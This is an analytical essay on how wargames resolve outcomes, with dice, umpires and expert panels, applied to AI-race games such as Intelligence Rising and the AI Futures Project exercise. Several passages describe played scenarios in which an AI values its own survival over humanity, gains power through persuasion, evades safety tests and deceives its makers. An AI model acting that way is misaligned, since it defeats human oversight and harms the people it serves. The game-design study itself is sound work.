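By the 1870s, some officers found this system slow and mechanical. *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) recounts an example from Jakob Meckel, a veteran of the Franco-Prussian War. Three platoons attack two entrenched platoons across open ground and lose a third of their men on the way. The sides are now equal in number, so under the old rules the attackers still have a good chance of winning. Meckel thought this absurd because the attackers' morale would have collapsed long before.

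Meckel kept the dice but gave the umpire control of the odds. After each stage of the attack, the umpire considered the attackers' condition and could lower their chances from "medium" to "small" and then "smallest" before the next roll. Schuurman thinks this probably made the game more realistic, but it also slowed down a game that was already slow.

Julius von Verdy du Vernois, who had served on the Prussian general staff, went further in 1876 and did without dice, tables or detailed rules. He modelled his game on the staff ride, in which officers commanded imaginary troops over real ground and an umpire decided the battles as he saw fit. The umpire was supposed to justify his decisions afterwards. Verdy thought novices got lost in the old rules, which the Hoover Institution describes in its archive as an increasingly rigid system of charts and tables. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant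 History (including First Generation war games)* adds that many players had begun to exploit the rules to win, and so learned more about the rulebook than about war.

Julius Naumann, who published his own rules in 1877, defended dice by arguing that players would see an umpire's rulings as biased and that dice would reduce this perception. Heinemann adds that many umpires had little or no experience of combat, which made their judgement harder to trust. He also rejects the common belief that the free form simply replaced the rigid one. According to Epstein, current handbooks describe both, and the US Naval War College's handbook includes a semi-rigid form in which the rules produce a result that the lead adjudicator may overrule.

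Both sides' objections are stronger for AI wargames. Naumann's contemporaries could look for an umpire who had been in a battle, but nobody has been through the development of AGI. There is also no equivalent of the shooting-range tests that Reisswitz used for his casualty figures. Even with those tests, his casualties from gunfire were so high that a group of officers began to rework them in 1826, and an 1846 edition made infantry fire deadlier again. These corrections were possible because Reisswitz had published his figures.

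### A race decided by dice

The research rule in Intelligence Rising, which gives a project one die for each unit of talent, is closer to Reisswitz's approach than to Verdy's. Suppose, for illustration, that a project succeeds if any die shows a 6. With three dice, the chance of failure each turn is (5/6)³, or 58 per cent, and the chance of success is 42 per cent. If the team keeps trying, there is an 11 per cent chance that the project will still be unfinished after four turns, which is eight years at two years a turn.

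Now suppose a company with four dice races one with three to the same technology. The leader succeeds in 52 per cent of turns and the follower in 42 per cent. In any one turn, there are four possibilities:

- only the leader succeeds: 0.52 × 0.58 = 30 per cent
- only the follower succeeds: 0.42 × 0.48 = 20 per cent
- both succeed: 0.52 × 0.42 = 22 per cent
- neither succeeds, and they roll again next turn: 28 per cent

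The race ends in one of the first three ways, which together make up 72 per cent. Dividing each one's probability by that total gives the leader only a 42 per cent chance of finishing first alone, despite having a third more talent. The follower has a 28 per cent chance, and the chance of a tie is 30 per cent.

The designer could instead use a fixed rule of steady progress. If each unit of talent adds one point a turn and the project needs 12 points, the leader finishes in three turns and the follower in four, so the leader always wins.

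The choice between these rules also affects how players behave. With steady progress, a player who is behind can work out that it will lose unless it steals the leader's work, attacks or makes a deal, whereas with dice it can reasonably keep racing and hope to catch up. Losing governments in Intelligence Rising sometimes attacked, and a designer using a game to study how readily real governments would attack should expect the answer to depend partly on the research rule.

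Ties should also be interpreted with caution. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising report that several teams often reach AGI or its equivalent on the final turn. This happens partly because teams build on the same published breakthrough. But the two companies in the invented race share nothing and still tie 30 per cent of the time, because everything that happens within a turn counts as simultaneous. In a two-year turn, a company could be twenty months ahead of its rival and still tie.

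### What chance adds and what it costs

The obvious benefit of dice is that they allow upsets. A leading team that can lose has to consider what it would do if its rival overtook it, and a government cannot base its whole policy on one company's success. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that running many games gave them respect for arbitrary events. They compare the dice to moments in the Cold War when one person's decision probably prevented a nuclear war, such as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be false.

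Dice also give players a reason to hedge. If four units of talent were certain to finish a project, a team would have no use for a second approach. Under the invented rule, a team that splits four dice evenly between two projects has a 52 per cent chance of finishing at least one, the same as with all four dice on a single project, and a 9 per cent chance of finishing both. Reisswitz wanted to teach the same lesson with reserves, but here it is partly an accident of the rule. A second 6 on the same project is worth nothing, so teams do better by spreading their talent. If concentrating talent works better in real research, players will learn the wrong habit.

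The main drawback is that one roll can decide a run. If a roll lets the smaller company win, the players may look for a strategy that explains the win. They may also blame the dice for a loss that better choices could have prevented. Epstein mentions a rule of thumb among practitioners that players accept defeat if they understand why they lost, though he could not trace it to a published source and did not test it.

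One remedy is to keep the dice but reduce their effect. In a modified version of steady progress, each team also rolls one die a turn, gaining an extra point on a 6 and losing a point on a 1. The leader finishes in three turns 70 per cent of the time and otherwise in four. It wins alone in 80 per cent of races and ties in nearly all the rest. The follower finishes first in only one race in 729. Players still cannot be sure when a technology will arrive, but upsets, which were one reason for using dice, almost never happen.

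A designer could also keep the first rule but make the companies develop four technologies one after another, so that no single roll decides the race.

| Research rule | Leader first | Follower first | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 6 on any die finishes the project | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| The same rule, four technologies in succession | 60% | 30% | 9% |
| Steady progress with a small roll | 80% | 0.1% | 20% |
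| Steady progress without dice | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The longer race has fewer ties, and the leader wins about two-thirds of the races that have a single winner, up from three-fifths. However, the leader needs almost eight turns on average to finish, while Intelligence Rising lasts four to six turns. The designer would have to make each step easier or accept that many races will not finish.

The facilitator can also state the probability before rolling. If she says that a theft has a one in three chance and it succeeds, the victim's players know that they were unlucky and can still ask whether one in three was too high a risk. Players can also challenge the figure before they know whom it will hurt. But the four-team game described at the start has 48 actions over six turns, so one minute of argument about each would add 48 minutes. Stated odds may also tell players more than a real government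 would know. To avoid this, the facilitator can write the figure down and reveal it afterwards.

Replaying the game from just before a decisive roll lets the players show what they would have done after the other result. This takes at least one more turn, or 44 minutes in the same game, and the players now know things they didn't know the first time. The difference between the two endings also doesn't measure the effect of the roll alone. Epstein decided against replaying whole games because players who receive a different ruling go on to make different decisions, and the effects become impossible to separate.

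The easiest remedy is to describe in the debrief what would have happened if the dice had gone the other way. The facilitator might explain that if the theft had failed, the inspection offer would have reached Beijing before any scandal, and ask the teams how they would have responded. This takes a few minutes and makes it harder to treat the actual ending as inevitable, but the players' answers are guesses made without the pressure of the game. The discussion would fit easily into the debrief that Avin and colleagues describe, in which the facilitator reveals any hidden information and players record their disagreements with how actions were resolved.

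None of these remedies corrects bad odds. If a facilitator puts the chance of a theft at one in three when it is really one in twenty, stating the odds openly, replaying both results or adding more runs will not fix the error.

### The safety of an advanced AI system

Bad odds matter most at the end of Intelligence Rising. Once a team deploys AGI or an equally powerful collection of specialized systems, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. Each deploying team rolls separately, and the ending goes badly if any system is unsafe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that in virtually all of the races they describe, the fate of humanity ultimately depends on dice rolls. Even when states agree to slow down and everyone keeps the agreement, the facilitator typically still needs a roll to determine the ending.

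The facilitators resolved this question differently. Their study calls the variations small and says that they shared lessons with one another, but it does not report how the odds differed. The judgement is hard to standardize because pieces of safety research are not interchangeable. Companies often neglected this research until late in the game and then rushed to fill the gaps. The facilitator has to decide how much that work helps and whether research meant for one system would transfer to another.

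Suppose two facilitators watch identical games. The first thinks the last-minute research was adequate and gives the system a 90 per cent chance of being safe, so a roll of 1 to 9 on a ten-sided die means it is safe. The second thinks the company ran out of time to adapt the research and gives the system a 60 per cent chance, so only a roll of 1 to 6 means it is safe. If both roll a 7, the world is saved in the first game and destroyed in the second. The two groups made the same decisions, but they may draw opposite conclusions about whether a company can leave safety until the end.

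Rolling separately for each system also assumes that the systems fail independently. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 80 per cent with one deployment, 64 per cent with two and 51 per cent with three. This makes a race with several winners much more dangerous than a race with one. The assumption is fair if the teams' systems fail for unrelated reasons. But if they all depend on the same published safety research, they may all be safe or all be unsafe, and a single roll for everyone would be more realistic. The danger would then stay at 20 per cent however many teams deployed. Separate rolls therefore make the argument for stopping a race much stronger, through an assumption that no player chose.

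Players' decisions before the roll are better evidence than its result because they do not depend on how the dice fall. In almost all games, facilitators explicitly offered the deploying team the option to delay. Some groups had agreed to pause at an earlier stage, but no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though many of the players knew about AI risk. These refusals to delay were real decisions made by people under pressure. They would be more informative if the facilitator had stated the odds, since accepting a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is different from accepting a 40 per cent chance.

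Epstein's preprint suggests checking how fragile a conclusion is by counting the rulings it depends on. In the exercise he studied, the finding that players would adopt a condition on releasing future AI agents depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games the first time each judge ruled on them, and a second round of rulings overturned it in only one game, under one judge. The finding that the next generation of agents would resume its predecessors' work depended on 15 rulings, and the number of games in which it appeared changed every time a judge ruled again. Epstein offers the link between the number of rulings and a finding's stability as a hypothesis, because he had only four findings to compare. By this measure, the ending of an Intelligence Rising game is extremely fragile, since it may depend on a single safety ruling.

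### Expert panels and false precision

A group of experts can judge what happens, so that the result depends less on the whims of a single facilitator. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, defend this practice at the US Naval War College, where they work. Specialists there assess the players' moves using the best available data and their own judgement, debate what would happen, and roll dice to help settle the result. The panel can consider circumstances that no rulebook covers, and the dice keep it from always choosing the result it thinks most likely.

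A panel needs a way to turn several opinions into one set of odds. Epstein describes a method from Tom Mouat, a British wargame designer, in which everyone estimates the chance of success independently and all reveal their figures at once, so that nobody can follow the most senior person. Groups of fewer than about twenty use the median. If five people put the chance of a successful theft at 20, 30, 35, 40 and 90 per cent, the facilitator rolls against 35, whereas the one outlier would have pulled an average up to 43. Mouat also records how far apart the estimates are, since the disagreement may be a finding.

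Epstein tried a version of this with four AI judges, but their disagreement was uninformative. Their median ruling overturned the rulebook's outcome in 10.5 per cent of cases when the judges were far apart and 9.1 per cent when they were close together. The judges could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. Human experts may be better at noticing the limits of their knowledge, but the experiment did not include any.

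Compton and colleagues object to calls for computer models to do more of the adjudication, because they think computed results carry false precision. A model of a future war depends on guesses about untested weapons and the enemy's behaviour, and errors in these guesses compound as thousands of simulated ships and aircraft interact over several days. Yet the results are presented as detailed charts and exact probabilities, which people tend to accept without question. Players may then try to outwit the model instead of their opponents.

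The charge of false precision applies at least as well to AI wargames. A program could multiply a company's safety spending by the quality of its researchers and report that its new system has a 63.7 per cent chance of being safe. Even if the arithmetic were correct, the figure would be misleadingly precise, because nobody has measured how either factor affects safety.

Compton and colleagues contrast this with human adjudicators, whose reasoning they call "transparent, debatable, and adjustable". That is true when adjudicators explain their rulings, but a facilitator who only announces that the theft failed gives the players no reasoning to debate. A model's assumptions may be hard to find in its code, but critics can still examine and change them after the game, whereas an unstated judgement leaves no record. Epstein cites a study of wargame failures by CNA, an American research organization.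 In the failure CNA calls the "hand wave", events break the game's own rules because the umpires have lost track of their assumptions. CNA recommends recording the main assumptions behind each ruling.

Epstein's panel of AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. It turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the total number of successes rose by only eight. An organizer who checked whether the panel was too generous by counting successes would have seen little wrong, even though different players were winning.

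Even a crude rule is easier to criticize when it is written down, as the rulebook in the same experiment shows. A player states the odds of an action and lists points for and against it. Each point in favour adds one to the roll of a twenty-sided die, worth about five percentage points, and each point against subtracts one, up to three either way. Players claimed an average 58.5 per cent chance of success, which the adjustments raised to 74.3 per cent. Anyone reading the rule can see that it rewards players who think of more advantages than drawbacks, and can propose a better one.

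The Naval War College also uses a compromise that keeps some strengths of both approaches. Before its games, experts meet to agree on the probabilities of common engagements, such as a missile attack on a ship, and put them in tables for the adjudicators. Compton and colleagues accept that computer models can help with these estimates and with questions that depend mostly on physics, such as which sensors can detect which ships. The adjudicators can then concentrate on events that nobody foresaw.

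An AI wargame could have a similar table for thefts of AI models, failed training runs and safety tests. The table would save time and make different groups' games easier to compare. But naval experts have data on at least some of their weapons, while a table about AGI would mostly record what a few people believed at the time. The designer should list those people's names and reasons beside the figures, and keep the figures rough. The evidence probably doesn't support odds finer than sixths, which players can roll on one ordinary die.

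## The AI Futures Project exercise and the cost of a long game

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise starts with a dice roll that determines the AI's values, and one player spends the rest of the afternoon acting on them. In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll near the end decides whether an advanced AI system is safe. The Project is a small American research group that published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI, and superhuman AI exists by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one disastrous for humanity and one not, and the exercise lets players explore others.

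The Project drew on about 25 sessions of the exercise to write *AI 2027*, and sessions now use that scenario's pace of AI progress. A session that ends much as the scenario does is therefore poor evidence for the forecast. More than 200 people have taken part, including experts and policymakers, according to a profile of the Project published by SHRM, an American association for human resources staff.

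### Half an hour for a few months

The AI Futures Project allows four hours for the exercise and recommends 8 to 14 players. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a session announcement from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, outlines the rules. The story begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. The roles are the US government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves.

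Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months, so a four-hour game has at most eight turns and covers eight months to two years. Intelligence Rising covers two years in a single round of about 30 minutes. Covering less time per turn lets players see a crisis start and respond to it the next month, but a chip factory that takes three years to build won't open before the game ends.

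Players do whatever they think their actor would do, given what it knows and wants, rather than choosing from a menu of actions. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions, and rolls dice when the result is uncertain. Ruling only on contested actions saves a lot of time. Suppose twelve players each act once in a 30-minute turn, and discussion takes up half of it. A facilitator who had to rule on every action would have 75 seconds for each. If only four actions are contested, she has almost four minutes for each.

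Few of the rules seem to be public. A programmer who wanted to help the Project build an online version asked for a write-up because the *AI 2027* website had "precious little mechanical information". Without a write-up, two facilitators may run quite different games under the same name.

Most sessions end with the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. According to the AI Futures Project, governments sometimes notice too late and lose power to the leading company. Some sessions include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war. Cyberattacks occur in every session. They are more informative than the frequency of superintelligence, provided that the players choose them and not the facilitator.

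### One player as the AI

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a group of twelve. Other players took the roles of the US president and a chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. Adler first rolled dice to determine his character's values, and got an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over humanity's good. Every half hour, the game advanced a few months and his character became more capable, including at training its successors.

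Choosing the AI's values by dice roll gives the other players a reason to check what those values are. If the AI were always hostile, experienced players would treat it as an enemy from the first turn, and if it always shared human values, they could safely ignore the risk. Because the values are random, a company's leaders have to decide how far to trust a system whose goals they can't see.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, had earlier publicized The Treacherous Turn, a game that divides the roles differently. All the players together act as a single misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want (Kokotajlo, 2023, *The Treacherous Turn is finished! (AI-takeover-themed tabletop RPG)*). The game master plays the humans who oppose it. Several people can probably devise better plans for the AI than one can, but nobody plays a government, so the game reveals little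 about how governments would respond.

Both formats are limited by having a human play the AI. Adler thought his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. A facilitator can make up for this by letting the AI's actions succeed more easily, but may then go too far. After another session, a participant concluded that an AI could effectively take over the world through persuasion even before it was superhumanly persuasive, because every important person relied on AI advisers. The same participant was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercise. If the AI is too weak at planning and too strong at persuasion in the same game, the errors do not cancel out, and players would learn to guard against the wrong thing.

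### Millions of AIs and a few factions

The players in that session also had to represent millions of AI systems, so they grouped them into factions and tracked each faction's share of the total. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres made up 20 per cent of the AI population at first and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest factions controlled about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people.

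A reader of the participant's account thought this was too coarse. The reader expected thousands or millions of separate AIs, not a handful, because copies of one model can have different goals if their users give them different instructions. Players replied that a company would give essentially the same instructions to all the AIs working for it, which makes them one faction for most purposes. They acknowledged that the game had limited detail, since nobody can list millions of goals. During one phase the public had access to the most advanced AIs. These AIs did not change the outcome, though one player thought they might have if AI development had paused.

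The reply is reasonable for work that depends on computing power, such as research, but weaker for leaks and warnings. An AI with a tiny share of the world's computers could still discover that a leading model was deceiving its makers, and one convincing message might change a government's policy.

Having a person play the AI did produce details that a list of factions would not have included. One of the AIs' goals was to follow their specification, a document describing how a model should behave, so the group used OpenAI's real one. The AIs gave priority first to principles such as human rights and then to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator writes. When a power struggle broke out inside an American company, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions. The company's safety tests had not detected that the AI sought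 power, because they mainly checked for blatant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway.

### Who asks for the pause

The same participant had played two variants of the exercise. In "Plan A", which the humans won easily, the US government was more competent and more worried about AI than the Project expects, and it led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. In "Optimal China", which the AIs won easily, the Chinese government had these qualities instead, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable.

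The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. If the United States proposes a pause and China refuses, the United States can still win the race by accepting some risk of losing control, so China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. China has much less computing power and fewer allies. Its team could not get even economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. China could put all its resources into catching up and still have nothing to offer an American government that was unconcerned about AI takeover.

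Kokotajlo thought the Chinese team had been too cautious. He would like to play again to see whether China could win by pressing harder for a deal early. But the scenario starts only about nine months before superintelligence, or three to nine turns. A team that spends the first two turns exploring what others want may have used up most of its chances. Starting the story a year earlier would give China more time but add at least four turns, or two hours of play.

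The contrast between the variants is suggestive, but it comes from only one session of each. Besides the country that wanted a pause, the players, their skill and the AI's goals may also have differed.

### Reactions to reactions

A treaty takes several turns to fail, because one government has to propose it, another has to accept, one side has to cheat, and the other has to decide how to respond. A three-turn game ends before the last step, so an observer may see only successful negotiations. In an eight-turn game, the victim has time to retaliate, and an ally who dislikes the retaliation has time to change sides.

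A long game also gives unintended consequences time to appear. In Optimal China, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, then became even more important, because each month of its production was a larger part of what remained. If the world's computers represent twenty months of Taiwanese production, for example, one month's output is 5 per cent of the total. If missiles destroy three-quarters of those computers, that share rises to 20 per cent, and a government that had given up on controlling Taiwan has a new reason to try.

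### What the hours cost

Twelve people playing for four hours use 48 hours of working time, not counting the facilitator's. Ten runs would use 480 hours, and ten is still few for comparing two conditions. For that reason alone, most groups will probably play only once.

Long sessions may also change who attends. *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn't Ready*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), opens with an imagined Pentagon wargame to which four-star generals and undersecretaries are invited, but other duties keep them away and substitutes attend in their place. ARI says that American wargames have involved fewer high-ranking officials since the Cold War, and blames bureaucracy more than the length of the games. Still, an official who can spare an hour may send an aide to a game that takes all afternoon. If the game was meant to prepare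 the official for a crisis, it fails to do so, even if the aide plays the role well.

Tiredness is a particular problem in a story that speeds up, because players meet the most powerful AI systems in the last turns, after three hours of negotiating. If a president then approves a dangerous deployment without asking many questions, an observer cannot easily tell whether the player was responding to the pressure of the race or was tired. To help separate the two, the designer could have a second group start fresh from the situation at the end of the fifth turn and compare the groups' decisions.

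A longer game also depends on more rulings by the same facilitator. Suppose one ruling per turn determines the story, and another facilitator would have a one in ten chance of ruling differently each time. The chance that both would have told the same story is 66 per cent after four turns (0.9⁴) and 43 per cent after eight (0.9⁸). The late consequences that make a long game worthwhile therefore depend most on the facilitator's opinions. One participant, who said the exercise took more than six hours, wished the responses to creative strategies did not depend on a game master's hurried judgements.

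### Twelve short turns or four long ones

In a four-hour game, more complicated actions mean fewer turns. The table applies the time budget from the start of this report to two invented games, each with four teams taking two actions per turn.

| | Menu of actions | Open actions |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion per turn | 12 min | 20 min |
| Time to resolve one action | 1 min | 5 min |
| Length of a turn | 20 min | 60 min |
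| Turns in four hours | 12 | 4 |
| Actions in the whole game | 96 | 32 |
| Total time spent on rulings | 1 h 36 min | 2 h 40 min |

The menu suits questions about repeated choices, such as whether rivals keep an agreement they could break at any time. Suppose the teams sign a treaty in the first turn, and in each later turn there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody breaks it. The treaty survives to the end in 73 per cent of the open games, which have three later turns, but in only 31 per cent of the menu games, which have eleven. An observer of the open games might overestimate how robust treaties are because the players had few chances to break them.

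Open actions suit questions about what an actor could do, such as how China might make a pause attractive to Washington. Negotiators also need time to work out who would inspect the data centres, and twelve minutes is hardly enough to agree on the wording. But they probably won't learn in four turns whether the inspections work.

A menu saves time only if the players understand it. Half an hour spent explaining the rules would take up as much time as a turn and a half of the menu game. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, warns that teaching wargames with strict rules and compressed schedules can become too abstract to resemble reality, and that players can end up focusing on the rules instead of learning. Earlier games at the college with strict rules and laborious adjudication had mixed results. During the 2026 academic year, a few seminars tried a simpler tabletop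 exercise and used language models to speed up adjudication.

If a model helped the facilitator resolve an open action in two minutes instead of five, a turn in the table's open game would take 36 minutes, and there would be time for six turns in the afternoon. Discussion would then take up more than half of each turn, and a model cannot shorten it without taking over the players' part in it.

The AI Futures Project's exercise compromises by running up to eight turns with open actions. It makes time for them by keeping discussions short and letting uncontested actions succeed. A facilitator can also vary how much time a turn covers, using three-month turns while little is happening and one-month turns during a crisis. This leaves more playing time for the decisions that matter most, though players may guess from a shorter turn that trouble is coming.

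### A game spread over 17 days

A long game can be spread over several days. *Utopia or Oblivion?* (Gartenstein-Ross and Urban, 2023) draws on a game of the same name to discuss how wargames can help people think about the future. The firm Valens Global ran the game online from 25 March to 10 April 2021 for Canada's defence department and Johns Hopkins University. AI was only part of its subject. The themes were climate change, violent groups' use of new technologies, and challenges to state sovereignty. The teams included Canada's foreign ministry, the US State Department, the American intelligence agencies, the UN Secretariat, Mexico and Google.

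The game had five turns, averaging more than three days each. In each turn, a team could take three actions of any kind, negotiate two agreements and answer any number of memos that called for a decision. A team could order an airstrike, for example, but the referees decided whether it killed its target. They reported the results in the next turn through invented news articles, tweets and intelligence memos.

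If six teams used all their actions, the referees would have to resolve 18 per turn and 90 over the whole game. At five minutes each, the rulings would take seven and a half hours, which is too long for an afternoon. If the game is spread over two weeks, referees can do this work while the players are away.

The first three turns took place in 2026 and the last two in 2036. Gartenstein-Ross and Urban explain that many wargames cover only weeks or months, so players have no reason to think further ahead. The ten-year jump was supposed to make players live with their early decisions. Judging by a chat log, it affected their planning. Canadian players found an American climate initiative "half-baked" and, with the jump approaching, made their own agreement with Mexico. They valued it at 30 billion dollars over the decade, enough by their own figures for more than 40 large desalination plants.

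But the referees decided what ten years of such policies had achieved. By 2036, Jordan had gone from drought and unrest to regional leadership in climate management, helped by American and Israeli contributions and new ways of controlling the weather. An invented company run by Elon Musk, which no team controlled, also made progress on the climate. It is therefore hard to say how much the teams' own choices mattered. The players could see the results of their early decisions but had only two turns left to respond. They had less chance to react to one another over a decade of story than players can have over eight months in the AI Futures exercise.

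Gartenstein-Ross and Urban concluded that open actions are best for exploring the future, because strict rules limit creativity and designers should learn from the players too. They acknowledge that such a game takes longer to prepare and that referees must improvise more. They also think people pay too much attention to how wargames end. In their experience, endings can differ widely, while some of the dilemmas and institutional habits players encounter are very consistent. They do not give figures, and Gartenstein-Ross's own firm designed the games, but their advice fits the format well. The teams talked on Slack, a messaging service, so the designers could read the arguments behind each decision afterwards without placing a note-taker at every table.

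They also suggest running the same game several times and comparing the results. That would take a lot of work here. The referees could reuse the opening articles and videos, but they would have to make new ones for each later turn, since every group would create a different world.

### An online version without a facilitator

The AI Futures Project has considered a different way to make long games easier to run. In 2025 it advertised for a developer in a LessWrong post, *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*. Language models would play the other characters, so nobody would have to facilitate. The Project hoped millions of people would eventually play. It expected the online game to look and feel very different from the live exercise but convey similar content. One commenter urged the Project to design for several players from the start, so that any mixture of people and models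 could take part.

Other groups have built similar games. *Rehearsing the Future* presents a single-player digital exercise as a way to bring a tool of armies and policy elites into classrooms and charities. Contrary Research has a game for five teams, set in a world inspired by *AI 2027*, in which an AI game master processes everyone's actions at once. It advertises the game as having no dice and no luck. A game without dice can still involve luck, as the inconsistent rulings of Epstein's AI judges showed.

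The Project does not appear to have released its own online version by October 2026. In June 2026, its profile in the job listings of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, *AI Futures Project*, mentioned only the tabletop exercise and advertised an opening for a policy researcher, not a game developer. A short profile could easily leave out an unfinished version, so the Project may still be planning to release one.

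## The Endgame and what forty players in three rounds can show

The AI Futures Project's exercise takes about a dozen players four hours. In 2026 D. Scott Phoenix ran The Endgame, a game about an AI race, with about 40 players in roughly an hour and a half. The game had to be quick to teach because he was about to present it to AI executives at a conference.

*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* is a review by a game designer who took part in a test in Berkeley, California. Teams of three played roles that included OpenAI, Anthropic, the American and Chinese governments, "Capital" (the investors), "The Public" and "The AI". Over three rounds, the teams made deals and announced actions, and the game master, Phoenix, decided the results.

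This kind of game is a megagame, in which dozens of players in many teams act and negotiate at the same time. Vice's *How I survived a zombie apocalypse* traces the format to Paddy Griffith, a lecturer at Sandhurst, the British army's officer academy, who developed it from large wargames he ran for students. According to Vice, megagames are especially good at modelling hierarchy because a faction has players at several levels of authority. A government could have a president, ministers and an intelligence chief who disagree with one another. The Endgame instead used most of its players to represent more actors.

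### Two minutes for each team

Ninety minutes over three rounds leaves 30 minutes a round, and 40 players make about 13 teams of three. The table compares this with an invented game that puts the same number of people into five larger teams.

| | 13 teams of three | Five teams of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of teams that may want to negotiate | 78 | 10 |
| Game master's time per team, with no discussion | 2 min 18 s | 6 min |
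| Game master's time per team, with 15 minutes of discussion | 1 min 9 s | 3 min |

A game master can hear an action and announce a result in a minute or two, but has little time to ask how a company would pay for it or to let a rival object. At three minutes per action, as in the time budget's illustrative game, resolving actions would take 39 minutes a round here, even if each team took only one.

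Time to negotiate is just as limited. The three members of a team can split up and talk to different teams, but 39 people can hold at most 19 two-person meetings at once. If every pair of teams met for five minutes, the 78 meetings would take at least 25 minutes, nearly the whole round. In practice, most pairs of teams will not talk, even if they have an interest in a deal.

Three rounds also leave players little time to respond to each other's reactions, and they don't see the consequences of anything that starts in the last round.

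### Actions without a budget

The Endgame did not track money, computing power or staff. OpenAI's players could release a new model by declaring that they had, and China's players could launch a cyberattack on the United States in the same way. Phoenix trusted the players to stay in character and used his own judgement for the rest.

This saved time because players had almost no rules to learn. But the reviewer found it hard to tell what the game master would allow. It was unclear whether a team could build new chip factories in the Texas desert as its action, whether it could do something else in the same round, and what would happen if an action wrecked the entire AI industry.

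When a game doesn't limit actions, a team's strength depends partly on how boldly its players ask. A bold player running a struggling company might announce three factories, while a cautious player running China asks for one. An observer could then mistake a difference between the players for a difference between the actors they play. Intelligence Rising reduces this problem by limiting each team to two policy actions a turn.

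### Teams with little to do

An earlier version of The Endgame had a European Union team, but according to the reviewer, its players apparently found little to do. The Berkeley version omitted that team, which freed three people for other roles but left only two states in the game, the United States and China. The reviewer thought this might presuppose a conflict between them. The two did go to war early in the test, but there was no comparison game to show whether a third power would have made a difference.

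The EU players might have been idle because the EU has little influence over AI, because the rules gave its influence no effect, or because three people could not think how to use it. The AI race game from Contrary Research gives one of its five teams to the EU, Britain and their allies. This team has limited computing power and no leading AI company, but it has regulatory authority and the task of stopping any one actor from dominating. It therefore has something to attempt each round, though regulation will matter only if the game master rules that companies lose money when Europe shuts them out.

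The three players on the Public team spent two rounds grumbling and worrying, then attempted a coup against the American government, and the game ended with the conflict unresolved. Real publics vote, strike, change jobs and stop buying things, mostly a little at a time. But the Public team had the same kind of turn as a company or a government, so it needed an action that three people could announce, and a coup fits that format better than a gradual loss of trust. The players may also have been bored. For these reasons, the coup should not be read as a prediction of unrest.

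More broadly, the reviewer criticizes The Endgame for applying the same rules to very different actors. For example, three people shared the resources of "Capital", although investors want different things. One might sell shares in Google to buy into OpenAI, while another has less money and cares mainly about military AI. If they have to agree on one action, the game leaves out the competition between them.

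Some testers didn't know whether the AI team represented a superintelligence or people misusing powerful models whose safeguards they had broken. The other teams needed to know because they might arrest criminals but would have to respond quite differently to a superintelligence.

Minor roles can work if their players have access to something that others want. *Ada Palmer inventing the Renaissance* describes a classroom simulation of a papal election in 1492, run by a historian at the University of Chicago. Some of its sixty students play powerful cardinals, and others play officials who count votes, guard doors or hand out food. The officials cannot vote, but they can listen, watch and whisper, which makes them useful to those who vote. This design takes a lot of work. Each student gets more than twenty pages of material, the simulation lasts three weeks, and seventy volunteers and twenty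 chroniclers support it.

At the other extreme, Over/Under, an online science-fiction wargame, had more than 1,000 players. According to Save vs. Total Party Kill, a blog by one of them, a much smaller group of "bosses" made the actual decisions. The blogger joined a mercenary squad and mostly turned up and posted when its leader called. That can be enjoyable, but a designer who wants to study decisions will get few from such a player.

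### What the remedies would cost

The reviewer proposes to give each kind of actor its own powers. States would regulate, trade and fight. Companies would raise money and train models, with a fixed job for each team member. Investors would act as individuals and buy stakes that give them some control of companies. One player might run the news media, as in the megagame Watch the Skies!, where a player interviews the others and writes hourly bulletins. A crowd of spectators could play the public, perhaps led by labour leaders or anti-AI campaigners, though the reviewer had not settled how this would work.

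Players would then have more to learn, because they need to know their own powers and enough about everyone else's to bargain. *agi development role playing game*, the variant of Intelligence Rising with a team of safety researchers, avoids some of the teaching by giving each of its four groups a secret set of goals, resources and weaknesses. But the organizers have to write these beforehand, and a group can't easily judge what a rival can offer. The format also scales badly. The four groups present up to eight public actions in ten minutes, or 75 seconds per action. At the same pace, 13 teams would need more than half an hour each round to present their actions.

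Another remedy is to limit actions with five resources: chip fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. Chip factories would be slow and expensive to build, and losing them would be devastating. OpenAI could no longer release a model just by saying so, and a government that spent its money on a war would have less for data centres. But 13 teams with five resources each would have 65 numbers to update, the kind of overhead War Room warns about.

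In the reviewer's last major change, the AI players would start mostly as spectators. As companies built better models, the AI players would gain abilities such as launching cyberattacks, persuading people and taking control of computers or military units. Only they and the game master would know how strong the AI was. Each new model would earn its company money but carry some risk of being dangerous. At the top level, the AI would be almost unstoppable unless the whole world united against it.

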